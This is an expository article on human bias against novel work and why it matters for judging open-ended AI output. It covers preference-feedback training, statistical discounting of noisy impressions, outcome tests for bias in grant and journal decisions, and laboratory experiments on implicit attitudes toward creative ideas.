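# Human bias against novelty and the judging of unprecedented work

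## What it means to judge something without precedent

Human bias against novelty is the tendency of people to rate an idea, product or other work lower because it departs from what they already know. Psychologists look for it in the laboratory, and economists and sociologists in the decisions of funders, journals and firms. They disagree about how large it is and whether "bias" is the right word, since a judge who marks down an untested idea may only be allowing for the chance that it fails. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers use human ratings to train and steer AI systems. Some developers want those systems to make things nobody has made before, and someone has to judge whether the results are good.

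Physicists have already had to judge unprecedented designs produced by software. Rana Adhikari of Caltech, who led the team that optimised the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors in the mid-2000s, later looked for better designs using software first created by the physicist Mario Krenn. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the early outputs looked to Adhikari like a mess, with no symmetry or beauty. Even after a clean-up, he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light left the instrument. His team needed months to see why this helped. The design probably relied on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari reckons it would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive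 from the start. Krenn also doubted a computer-designed layout, in his case for entanglement swapping, a way of linking two particles that have never met. He was "convinced that it must be wrong", but it worked when a team led from Nanjing University built it.

Neither first reaction did any harm, because something other than opinion could settle the matter. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a simulator to compute how sensitive each candidate detector would be. Fifty designs beat the best human one, and the authors had first tuned the human design's parameters for each target, so that a win had to come from a new layout. Take away the simulator, give the physicist two minutes and a rating scale, and those designs would probably have gone in the bin. (Stories like these do come pre-selected. Nobody writes a magazine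 article about the outlandish design that looked wrong and was wrong.)

### Open-ended systems

The detector search had a fixed goal and a score that a computer could calculate. An open-ended system has no such goal and keeps producing *artifacts*, meaning anything that someone or something makes and others then judge, such as a design, a proof, a text or a simulated creature.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the definition most useful here. A system is open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. To make this exact they imagine an observer who watches the artifacts arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing everything up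 to time $t$. The system is novel if

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that however far ahead the observer looks, something still harder to predict lies further on. It is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that seeing more of the history always makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

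Their illustration is a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them surprising and can learn from them, so for the student the system is open-ended. An alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics would understand every design and find none surprising. A television showing random static also fails the definition, because once the viewer has worked out its statistics there is nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the surprises continue, but the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next one, so the viewer learns nothing.

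An observer can also stop learning from a system partway through its development. An average Go player watching the program AlphaZero improve will eventually find its style too strange to learn from, while an expert watching the same program will keep learning for longer. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can oversee and direct an open-ended system only while they at least partly understand what its artifacts mean.

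The two conditions don't require an artifact to be good. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, similarly object that an agent can generate novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They propose to count only useful information, defined as the minimum an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of expected reward, and they call an environment open-ended if an agent can keep that quantity growing at a steady rate. Suppose, for example, that an agent has ten levers, each with a fixed payoff that could be any number between 0 and 1. One pull reveals a payoff to infinitely many decimal places, which is technically an infinite amount of information, but choosing the best lever never takes more information than naming one of ten. This fixes the definition for settings that come with a reward.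 Where the reward is a person's opinion, that person must still judge whether the work is good.

### How human choices steer a system

*Preference feedback* is the usual way of turning such opinions into something a machine can optimise. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked with simulated robots and Atari games, and their procedure runs in a loop:

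1. The AI system acts, and the software picks two short clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that the two cannot be compared.
3. The researchers fit a *reward model*, a second network that assigns each clip a score, so that the scores predict the person's choices.
4. The system trains to earn a high predicted score, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

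The link between scores and choices is a formula that also underlies chess ratings. If the reward model gives clips $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, then the predicted chance that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Nobody had to define a backflip, because the raters could recognize one when they saw it. Relying on recognition is the method's great attraction, but it is also a worry when the work is unprecedented, because raters may not know what to look for.

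In the original set-up, the contractors took three to five seconds over the average comparison, whereas Adhikari's team spent months on one detector. When a rater marked two clips as incomparable, the researchers left that pair out of the data. The reward model was therefore never trained on the answer "I can't compare these", although it is a sensible response to something without precedent.

Developers of language models use the same scheme with two written answers in place of two clips. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) notes that the "chosen" answer need not be correct or even good, only better than the other answer shown. He also describes preference training as now just one part of what follows a model's initial training, alongside methods that reward answers a program can check. Human taste therefore matters most where no such check exists,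 which includes much open-ended work.

Choices can also steer a search directly, without a reward model. On the website Picbreeder, users picked images that appealed to them, the software bred variations from the picks, and other users carried on from there. No one set a target. Users found images such as a skull and a butterfly this way. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that an automated search with the same algorithm could not find such images again when they were its explicit goal. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) notes that other techniques have since done better at reaching those targets. Picbreeder is still the best reason to doubt that human raters must stifle open-ended search. But I think the evidence is clearly limited, because a skull and a butterfly are familiar things reached by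 an unfamiliar route, and we learn little from them about how users would have treated a picture that resembled nothing.

Guiding a search by human preferences also tends to pull it towards the average rater. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) observes that the common method maximises a model of averaged preferences, and proposes instead that people teach the system which outputs differ, so that it can search across those differences. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) took another approach in *OMNI*, using a language model to predict which tasks people would find interesting.

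### Novelty, creativity and quality

*Novelty* is how far an artifact departs from what already exists, either as measured or as a judge perceives it. *Quality* is how well the artifact does what it is for. *Creativity* combines the two. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* gives the definition most researchers accept, originality plus effectiveness. *Computational Creativity and Music Generation Systems* cites a review of more than 200 definitions whose criteria fell into two similar groups, novelty and value. The effectiveness requirement excludes what *The Language of Creativity* calls "original nonsense", things that are new but mean nothing to anyone.

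*Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* credits the psychologist Morris Stein with the first clear scholarly definition of creativity, which required that a group at some point in time accept the novel work as tenable, useful or satisfying. Under this definition, a group that rejects a work cannot have overlooked a creative one, because the work was not yet creative. Asking whether judges are mistaken therefore requires a notion of quality that does not depend on their approval, such as the measured performance of a detector or the later record of a funded project.

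Raters do blur novelty and creativity. In *Are children really more creative than adults?*, five trained raters scored 670 answers to a test of inventive uses for objects, and 324 drawings, for novelty, effectiveness and overall creativity. Their creativity scores followed perceived novelty more closely than effectiveness. So novelty can raise a score when raters are asked how creative something is, though the same rater might mark the same artifact down if asked which of several is better. Studies that appear to contradict each other may have asked their judges different questions.

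Rating novelty and usefulness on separate scales helps only partly. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* had readers rate stories for novelty (novel, original, rare) and usefulness (appropriate, feasible, publishable). But readers presumably judge what is publishable by what has already been published, so the usefulness score partly reflects familiarity. Researchers also disagree about whether more novelty always means more creativity. *Creativity Is Optimal Novelty and Maximal Positive Affect* describes the dispute over whether novelty is a threshold that a work either passes or fails, or a matter of degree.

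### Four ways a judgment can go wrong

When a judge gives a poor rating to a novel artifact that is in fact good, the rating may simply be noisy. With no similar case to compare, one judge guesses high, another guesses low, and the same judge might answer differently next week. Even if these errors average out across ratings, they can shrink a better answer's lead under preference feedback. Suppose raters who understood a novel answer would choose it over a conventional one 80% of the time, but its strangeness makes them choose at random in half the cases. They now choose it 65% of the time, and by the formula above its lead in the reward model shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.62. The novel answer still wins, but by less than it should. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a constant 10% chance that a rater answers at random, but a constant cannot correct for errors that become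 more common as the artifacts become stranger.

A lower average score is a different problem. If two answers are equally good but raters pick the conventional one in 60% of comparisons, the reward model will score it about 0.41 higher, and hiring more raters will only make the estimate of that gap more precise. The *novelty penalty* is the lower score that a more novel artifact receives, whatever the cause. Part of it may be a *rational discount*, a correct allowance for lower expected value or weaker evidence of quality. *Familiarity bias* is the part that favours the familiar beyond what its quality warrants.

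A judge who does not understand an artifact but still has to choose will rely on whatever features they can recognize. For text these may include length, which Lambert lists among the known problems with this method of judging. Such a judge may mistake a good design for a mess, or original nonsense for something profound. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) notes that certain preferences emerge only after people have inspected the artifact, so a quick choice may differ from the one the same person would make a day later. Adding raters will not help if none of them understands the artifact, but more time or a better explanation might. Hughes and colleagues suggest building systems whose goal is to teach their observers.

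The last possibility is self-interest. A judge may understand a new idea and think it good, but still score it down because its success would devalue the judge's own work or draw money away from it. This seems more likely among scientists reviewing their rivals than among contractors comparing chatbot answers, who have little to lose if the more unusual answer wins. If the contractors are paid by the item, their incentive is to work quickly.

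A single low score is consistent with all four explanations. Telling them apart requires a study designed to do so, for example by having the same judges rate the work again, comparing judges who know the field with judges who don't, or tracking how the rejected work turned out.

### Why look at grants, journals and products

Few AI systems have been open-ended for long enough to leave a record of what their human judges missed. Grant panels, journals and companies have been judging new work for decades, and researchers can often find out what became of it. Some researchers have also run experiments on grant review in which they could measure how novel each proposal was before anyone scored it. As with open-ended AI systems, a person with limited time compares something strange with something familiar, and that judgment determines what gets developed further.

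Grant reviewers and preference raters differ greatly, though. A grant reviewer is usually an expert who spends hours on a proposal and may be risking a scarce budget, while a preference rater may spend seconds and risk nothing. Reviewers often give scores on a scale, and raters mostly choose between two options. The novelty penalty could be smaller in AI training because nobody has to fund a failed experiment, or larger because a hurried layperson has little besides familiarity to go on. A scientist whom one funder rejects can also try another, whereas a reward model applies the same learned preferences to every output it scores. It is therefore an inference that findings about reviewers carry over to preference raters. The most direct support would have to come from preference data, where researchers have begun to look for a *typicality bias*, a liking for text to which a language model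 already assigns high probability.

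## When a lower score for a novel idea is rational and when it is a bias

A judge should mark strange ideas down if they usually turn out worse than ordinary ones, and there is some evidence that they do. *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search* (2001) argues that inventors who experiment with unfamiliar components and combinations produce less useful inventions on average, but also more variable ones, with more failures and more breakthroughs. Patent citation data supported the claim about variability. The lower average justifies a discount, but a judge who applies it will miss breakthroughs.

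### Good reasons for a discount

A novel idea can deserve a lower estimate even if novel ideas are just as good as familiar ones, because judges see them less clearly. Economists worked out the arithmetic for hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, asked what an employer should conclude from a test score when the test is less reliable for one group of applicants than for another. The same reasoning works for ideas. Let $q$ be an idea's true quality and $y = q + u$ the judge's impression of it, where $u$ is random error. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of quality is

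$$\hat{q} = (1-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma\, y, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(u)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of ideas of that kind. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight that the impression deserves. The rest of the weight goes to the average.

Suppose that quality has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, for familiar and unfamiliar ideas alike. The judge's error has a standard deviation of 5 for a familiar idea and 20 for an unfamiliar one. Then $\gamma$ is 100/125, or 0.8, for the familiar idea and 100/500, or 0.2, for the unfamiliar one. If both ideas seem to the judge to be worth 80, the judge should score the familiar idea at 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74 and the unfamiliar one at 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. The unfamiliar idea scores 18 points lower even though the judge isn't prejudiced against it.

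The gap matters most when a judge accepts only the highest-rated ideas. Suppose a funder backs every idea with an estimated quality above 60. A familiar idea needs an impression above 62.5 to pass, while an unfamiliar one needs an impression above 100. About 13% of familiar ideas pass and about 1.3% of unfamiliar ones, although the two groups are equally good. (If the scoring form stops at 100, no unfamiliar idea passes.) Aigner and Cain describe the same effect in hiring, where the group with the less reliable test is at a disadvantage if employers take only high scorers.

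A judge who dislikes risk has a further reason to score the unfamiliar idea lower, because the best estimate of its quality is less certain. The remaining variance is 80, against 20 for the familiar idea. Aigner and Cain model a cautious employer as subtracting a fixed multiple of this variance from the estimate. If the multiple is 0.1, the familiar idea loses 2 points and the unfamiliar one loses 8.

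A funder also cannot assume that a riskier proposal offers a larger reward. Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, point out that in finance, prices adjust until riskier investments offer higher expected returns. Research proposals have no such price, so a proposal can be very risky and still have little value if it succeeds.

### Where those reasons run out

Noise pulls low estimates up towards the middle as well as pulling high ones down. If the familiar and the unfamiliar idea both make an impression of 20, their estimates are 26 and 44, which puts the unfamiliar idea 18 points ahead. Over all ideas, the two groups have the same average estimate, 50. Anyone who uses noise to justify a low score for a promising unfamiliar idea must therefore also accept a generous score for an unfamiliar idea that looks hopeless.

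If novel proposals get lower scores on average across the whole range, noise alone cannot explain it. The proposals may really be worse, or the judges may be averse to risk or biased. Grant experiments have tested noise as an explanation, along with self-interest and the limits of what reviewers can take in.

Risk aversion is a weaker justification for a large funder than for a person who can make only one bet. Aigner and Cain doubted that it could explain large pay gaps, since big firms can spread their risks, less cautious employers will hire undervalued workers, and a large discount gives someone a reason to design a better test. An agency with thousands of grants can spread its risks too. Losses in research are also limited. Franzoni and Stephan note that most failed projects do no damage and just don't advance the field much, so the money spent is more like the price of a lottery ticket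 than a loss on an investment. A reviewer might still fear looking foolish for backing a failure, but the funder doesn't share that risk.

Reviewers seem to give risk a lot of weight. *Peer review*, a paper on mock grant evaluations, found that a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did. If a project's expected value is the value of success multiplied by its probability, halving either one does the same harm, so the calculation gives no reason to weight risks more heavily than strengths. The finding doesn't prove bias, because the proposals may have differed more in their risks than in their strengths. But reviewers who routinely focus on what might go wrong will underrate projects with a small chance of a very large success.

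A judge's belief about how good novel ideas are on average may also be wrong, and experience may not correct it. Aigner and Cain assume that competition drives out employers who misjudge a group, but that requires the employers or their rivals to keep hiring from the group. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that when people sample something less after a poor start, most end up underestimating it, even if they reason correctly from everything they have seen. For example, if a funder tries one unusual kind of project and it goes well, the funder backs more of them and learns what they are worth. If it goes badly, the funder stops and never finds out whether the first result was bad luck. Each rejection of novel work can therefore be sensible given the judge's beliefs, even though those beliefs remain too pessimistic.

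### When only the best result counts

So far the judge has been trying to estimate average quality, but some funders, and anyone running an open-ended search, may care mostly about a few outstanding results. Suppose that only ideas with a true quality above 75 are worth anything, and that two ideas each make an impression of 60. The judge estimates the familiar idea's true quality at 58 and the unfamiliar idea's at 52, so a judge who wants good average quality should pick the familiar one. But the familiar idea has almost no chance of exceeding 75, because the standard deviation around its estimate is only about 4.5. The unfamiliar idea has a lower estimate but a standard deviation of about 8.9, which makes its chance of exceeding 75 about seventy times higher.

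| Impression | Familiar: estimate | Familiar: chance above 75 | Unfamiliar: estimate | Unfamiliar: chance above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58 | 0.007% | 52 | 0.5% |
| 68 | 64.4 | 0.9% | 53.6 | 0.8% |
| 80 | 74 | 41% | 56 | 1.7% |

The best rule for the average therefore differs from the best rule for rare successes, but the difference is easy to overstate. In the table, the two ideas have about the same chance of a rare success at an impression of 68, and at 80 the familiar one is far ahead on both that chance and the average. A funder with enough familiar proposals that look excellent should back those first, even if it wants only breakthroughs.

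The case for novelty is much stronger if novel ideas vary more in quality, as the patent data suggest, than if they are only harder to judge. Suppose their quality averages only 45 but has a standard deviation of 20. Then 6.7% of novel ideas exceed 75, compared with 0.6% of familiar ones.

Variance can be valuable even when the outstanding result is unlikely. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes an organisation that wants a cheaper way to make a product and will end up using only one technology. The alpha process costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7.

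Omega looks worse by every ordinary standard, but the organisation should still develop it first. It can turn to alpha if omega fails, and it doesn't need to pay for alpha if omega succeeds. Starting with omega is worth slightly more, at 56.3 compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

Weitzman's general rule assigns each project a *reservation price* $z$, the guaranteed reward at which the searcher would be indifferent between taking the guarantee and trying the project. For a project with cost $c$, uncertain reward $X$ and no delay, it solves

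$$c = \mathbb{E}[\max(X - z,\, 0)].$$

The searcher tries the project with the highest $z$ first. Only rewards above $z$ enter the formula, so whether a project's failures are mild or total does not affect its place in the queue. With delay included, omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's about 55.8.

Machine learning researchers ran into the same problem when they wanted a language model to break records. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on one problem at a time, having it produce 512 candidate solutions per step while a program scored each one. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score, and they warn that this can lead a model to settle on safe, high-scoring answers over risky ones that might set a record. They replaced the average reward with

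$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the reward and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best results. For example, a strategy that always earns 1 has a higher average than one that earns 5 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. With $\beta = 1$, however, the safe strategy scores 1 on the new measure and the gamble about 2.8. The method set new records on almost every problem they tried. On one GPU programming task, its code ran in less than half the time of the best human entry.

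A search that favours ideas with a small chance of great success needs some way to tell afterwards which ones succeeded. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had a program that identified good candidates, and Weitzman assumes that the searcher learns exactly what a project is worth once it is finished. When the only score is a person's noisy impression, choosing the highest-scoring ideas mostly selects those that the person has greatly overrated. In the Bayesian example, an impression of 95 puts an unfamiliar idea in the top 2 or 3% of its kind, but its expected quality is only 59.

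Many grant agencies give little weight to the spread of reviewers' scores. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life-science research, ranks proposals mainly by their average score. A proposal that everyone finds decent can tie with one that half the panel loves and half dismisses. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked biomedical researchers with a record of NIH funding to rank real project abstracts paired with invented review scores. On a nine-point scale, the researchers would accept a mean score 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance. At that rate, a proposal that splits the panel evenly between 4 and 8 is worth 0.4 points more than one that everyone rates 6.

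The preference for projects that divided reviewers was stronger among researchers whose own field was close to the proposal. If agencies adopted those experts' preferences, about 10% of funding decisions would change. But Carson and colleagues measured which projects scientists would choose, not whether the disputed projects did better. Reviewers may disagree because an idea is bold or because the application is confusing.

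### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used *risk* for situations where people can measure the probabilities and *uncertainty* for those where they cannot. Franzoni and Stephan keep his distinction but not his names, because scientists and funding agencies use "risk" for both. They call the unmeasurable kind *ambiguity* or *radical uncertainty*.

In one example, two proposals have the same potential value. One uses a known method that has worked about 20% of the time. The reviewer has no evidence about the other's chance of success and guesses 20%. The two have the same expected value, but experiments on choice suggest that most people would prefer the first. People likewise prefer to draw from an urn they know is half red and half black rather than from one that one expert says is all red and another says is all black. This preference is called ambiguity aversion, and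 someone can have it without minding ordinary risk.

Decision theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is irrational. It violates the axioms of standard expected utility theory, but some theorists defend other rules for cases where nobody knows the odds. It looks least reasonable for a funder who can try more than once, because the funder learns more from a first attempt at a less familiar kind of work, so that attempt may be worth more. Suppose the guessed 20% means that the new method either never works or works 40% of the time, and that both are equally likely. A funder who tries the known method twice can expect 0.4 successes. A funder who tries the new method first, repeats it if it works and otherwise switches to the known one, can expect 0.44.

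The designers of the IceCube neutrino observatory at the South Pole planned to look for flashes of light in deep, clear ice. Everyone could see the value of detecting neutrinos from outside the solar system, but nobody could put a meaningful probability on successfully building the instrument. The original proposal assumed that the ice would be clear enough at around 500 metres, which was about a kilometre too shallow. But the team realised that the instrument it had placed too high was a very sensitive detector of supernovae, and the drilling also taught glaciologists about deep ice. In 2018 the finished observatory traced a neutrino to a distant galaxy.

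Franzoni and Stephan propose that reviewers score value and probability separately, and do the same for possible side benefits, which the NIH's criteria don't explicitly mention. When the value is clear but nobody can estimate the probability, they suggest first funding a test of whether the method works.

They also warn against treating novelty as a measure of risk. James Allison spent years on one approach to cancer immunotherapy, blocking a molecule that restrains the immune system, while doctors were sceptical and drug companies uninterested. Staying with it was arguably the risky choice. The work led to a drug that US regulators approved in 2011 and earned him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2018. A judge who marks down novel proposals to avoid risk may be marking down the wrong ones.

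### Testing a judge by results

The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which detects bias from what happens after a decision. If a bank is prejudiced against some group, it will lend only to the group's strongest applicants, so those loans will turn out better than its other loans. Similarly, if judges are biased against novelty, novel work that barely passes should later do better than familiar work that barely passes. An unbiased judge holds both to the same standard, so they should do equally well.

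Researchers often compare everything that passed, because they can't see which cases were borderline, and this can give the wrong answer about bias. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example of police searches. In one group, each driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and in another either 1% or 50%. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches in the first group and 50% in the second, which looks like discrimination even though the same rule applies to both groups. Simoiu and colleagues found that the problem also produced misleading results in data on 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. To address it, they estimate the decision thresholds directly, along with how risk varies within each group.

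For novelty, the error can hide a real bias. In the earlier example, the funder backs every idea with an estimate above 60. The familiar ideas that pass have an average quality of 64.5 and the unfamiliar ones 61.6, because the funder can pick out excellent familiar ideas more easily. A researcher comparing these averages would conclude that the funder is too lenient toward unfamiliar ideas. If the funder were biased against unfamiliar ideas and required an estimate of 62 from them, those that passed would average about 63.4. This is still below the average for familiar ideas, so the researcher would wrongly reach the same conclusion.

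Grant panels rank proposals, so a researcher can compare those near the cut-off. But *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) explains that a researcher can't tell from a ranking which candidates the judge thought equally good. The researcher has to compare candidates ranked next to each other, and the higher one may be better, which can hide a small bias. The problem shrinks as the list gets longer and the gaps between neighbours get smaller.

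Even perfect knowledge of the borderline cases might not show whether a judge is biased. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) includes journal editors among the gatekeepers the test might be applied to. It shows that a distaste for one group can look the same in the data as an honest error of prediction, a badly measured outcome, or the judge's pursuit of some other aim. That other aim can invalidate the test even if it has nothing to do with the group, for instance if an editor accepts weaker papers on a neglected disease. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defines bias more broadly, as any departure from ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. By that definition, a reviewer who wrongly believes that novel work is worthless is biased, even without disliking it.

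Citations counted after a few years may understate the impact of novel work, which Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* tends to gain recognition late. Later success is also a poor measure of how much difference a funding decision made if a familiar project would have been funded elsewhere and a novel one would have been abandoned.

A researcher who counts only spectacular successes can make the opposite mistake and see bias where there is none. Suppose two ideas are exactly at the funder's cut-off, each with an estimated quality of 60. The unfamiliar one has a 4.7% chance of exceeding 75, and the familiar one about 0.04%. Borderline novel work will produce over a hundred times as many hits as borderline familiar work, even though the funder has treated both kinds alike and maximised average quality. Canay and colleagues therefore insist on first specifying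 what an unbiased judge is supposed to maximise. A funder that asked its reviewers for solid work can't fairly accuse them of bias for missing unlikely successes.

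## Laboratory experiments on how people react to novel ideas

When a funder turns down a strange proposal, an outsider can seldom tell whether the funder disliked its novelty or sensibly expected it to fail. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the idea the same and change the judge's state of mind. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) reported two such experiments, which later researchers often cite. Mueller and colleagues suspected that people who sincerely want creative ideas also associate them with failure and risk, and that feeling uncertain brings those associations to mind.

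### Uncertainty and implicit associations

In the first experiment, researchers told 28 people that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, and told another 45 nothing about extra money. A pilot study had confirmed that the prospect of the lottery made people feel more uncertain. Everyone then rated their feelings about words such as "novel" and "practical", and took an *implicit association test*, which is designed to detect attitudes that people won't admit to or don't know they have.

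The test relies on timing. Words appear on a screen one by one, and the participant sorts each with one of two keys. In one round, the same key serves for creativity words (novel, inventive) and bad words (vomit, poison, agony), while the other key serves for practicality words and good words (sunshine, cake). In another round, creativity shares a key with the good words. Someone who links creativity with bad things should be slower in that round. The score is roughly

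$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{creative+good}} - \bar{t}_{\text{creative+bad}}}{s},$$

where $\bar{t}$ is the participant's average response time in a round and $s$ is the standard deviation of their times across both. A positive score means that the person leans against creativity and towards practicality.

The lottery group averaged 0.15 and the other group −0.23, a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ in their stated attitudes, and participants overall rated creativity about as positively as practicality.

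In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote a short essay, half arguing that every problem has only one correct solution and half that every problem has more than one. After the association test, they rated an idea for a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. Students who had argued for a single solution rated the shoe's creativity at 5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76 in the other group, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. This is a large effect for such a small intervention.

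But the students rated only one idea, with no ordinary shoe for comparison, so we can't tell whether the essay made them harsher on novel ideas or on everything. They also rated how creative the shoe was, using words like "novel" and "original", and did not say whether anyone should make it. Such ratings tend to follow novelty more than usefulness, as Lloyd-Cox, Pickering and Bhattacharya (2022) also note in *Evaluating Creativity*. A student who gave the shoe a 5, which is above the middle of the scale, may therefore have found it less new without thinking it any worse.

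The data also support the proposed mechanism only weakly. Controlling for association test scores reduced the essay's estimated effect on the shoe ratings only from 0.64 to 0.56 points, so the scores left about seven eighths of the effect unexplained. Students who reported feeling more uncertain about the idea did not rate it lower (correlation −0.01) or show more implicit bias.

Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, tried a different way of inducing uncertainty. They showed 192 students in South Korea a frightening scene from a horror film, a news report about child abuse that made viewers angry, or a cheerful wedding scene. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but psychologists associate fear with uncertainty and anger with certainty. The students then took a similar association test and rated two ideas, self-driving cars that communicate with one another and roads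 that generate electricity from footsteps. The frightened students rated the ideas about half a standard deviation less creative than the others did. Their association scores differed too:

| Experiment | Group | People | Average D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Might win extra money | 28 | 0.15 |
| Lottery | No mention of money | 45 | −0.23 |
| Essay | Only one correct solution | 70 | 0.07 |
| Essay | More than one correct solution | 70 | −0.16 |
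| Film clips | Fear | 65 | 0.08 |
| Film clips | Anger | 66 | −0.15 |
| Film clips | Happiness | 61 | −0.20 |

In all three experiments, the uncertain or frightened group scored only slightly above zero, which means it leaned slightly against creativity. None of these three averages differs reliably from zero by itself, but their pooled average of about 0.08 probably does. The other four groups leaned further in favour of creativity than the uncertain groups leaned against it. Uncertainty seems mostly to have removed a preference for creativity, so "bias against creativity" is a strong name for the finding.

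Even that interpretation may be too strong, because the score only measures people's attitudes to creativity relative to practicality. If people who feel uncertain come to like practical things more, the score rises even if their feelings about creativity stay the same. Psychologists also disagree about how well such scores predict behavior.

Lee and colleagues changed the procedure, so their study is a conceptual replication. Nobody seems to have repeated the original experiments exactly with a larger sample. Mueller and colleagues called their essay task a "prime", and research on priming has a troubled record. According to the website Replication Index, a 2016 meta-analysis of word-priming studies put the average effect at about a third of a standard deviation, but a 2022 reanalysis was much more pessimistic. Writing an essay is a less subtle treatment than glimpsing a word, so the problems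 with priming research are only a reason for caution.

Movement tracking, another implicit measure, has produced results in both directions. *Sticky tradition impedes selection of creative ideas* (2024) tracked people's hand movements as they chose between a traditional and a creative use for an object. Even when they picked the creative use, their hands veered towards the traditional one. In *The innovation bias*, Reis, Kim and colleagues (2025) used mouse tracking with pairs of products, such as a car and a self-driving car. In four experiments with 272 participants, the cursor veered towards the more innovative product. When the choice was between a carriage and a car, it veered towards the carriage.

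Reis and colleagues suggest that an innovative product has already been shown to work, while a creative idea has not. They also cite evidence that people's preference for tradition is much weaker when the creative idea is their own. Both points suggest that people doubt whether a new idea will work, rather than dislike anything new.

### Disagreement about novel ideas

Wayne Johnson and Devon Proudfoot (2024), in *Greater Variability in Judgements of the Value of Novel Ideas*, studied how much judges disagree. According to the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas*, they collected 1,088 business pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television show where entrepreneurs seek money from investors. Erman Misirlisoy, in *Why New Ideas Are Always Controversial*, reports that one group of 1,927 people rated the pitches for novelty, and another 1,000 rated the value of the 250 most novel and the 250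 least novel. Opinions of the most novel pitches varied 7.28% more than opinions of the least novel.

Audience ratings from the Sundance Film Festival also showed more disagreement about films in the more experimental categories than about those in the conventional ones. Such films might divide audiences for reasons besides novelty, since their makers often set out to push boundaries. Another of the five studies used abstract art, according to Nautilus' *Why We Reject New Ideas* (2024). Disagreement about abstract art can hardly be about whether it will work.

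The sandwich study best explains the pattern. Hospitality workers rated how well 40 sandwiches would sell, and they disagreed more about the unusual ones. But when the researchers asked some workers to imagine a restaurant specialising in sandwiches that no one had tried before, the conventional sandwiches caused more disagreement. Apparently, novelty divides people when they have no shared standard for judging it, and ordinary sandwiches can be just as hard to judge in a restaurant where novelty is expected.

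Johnson thinks people disagree about a new thing because they judge it by comparing it with different things they already know. As an army officer in Afghanistan, he proposed that soldiers leave their armoured vehicles and search the roads for buried bombs by eye. Some colleagues called the idea brilliant, and others doubted he would survive two weeks. He thinks the sceptics were drawing on their experience in Iraq, where the bombs were different and the idea would have been terrible.

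In the last study, 401 investors considered a product along with a graph of other people's ratings. The average rating was always the same, but some graphs showed close agreement and others a wide spread. Investors were 18% more likely to back the product when the raters agreed. They took disagreement as a sign of risk. If novel ideas provoke more disagreement, they will lose support even when their average rating is no lower.

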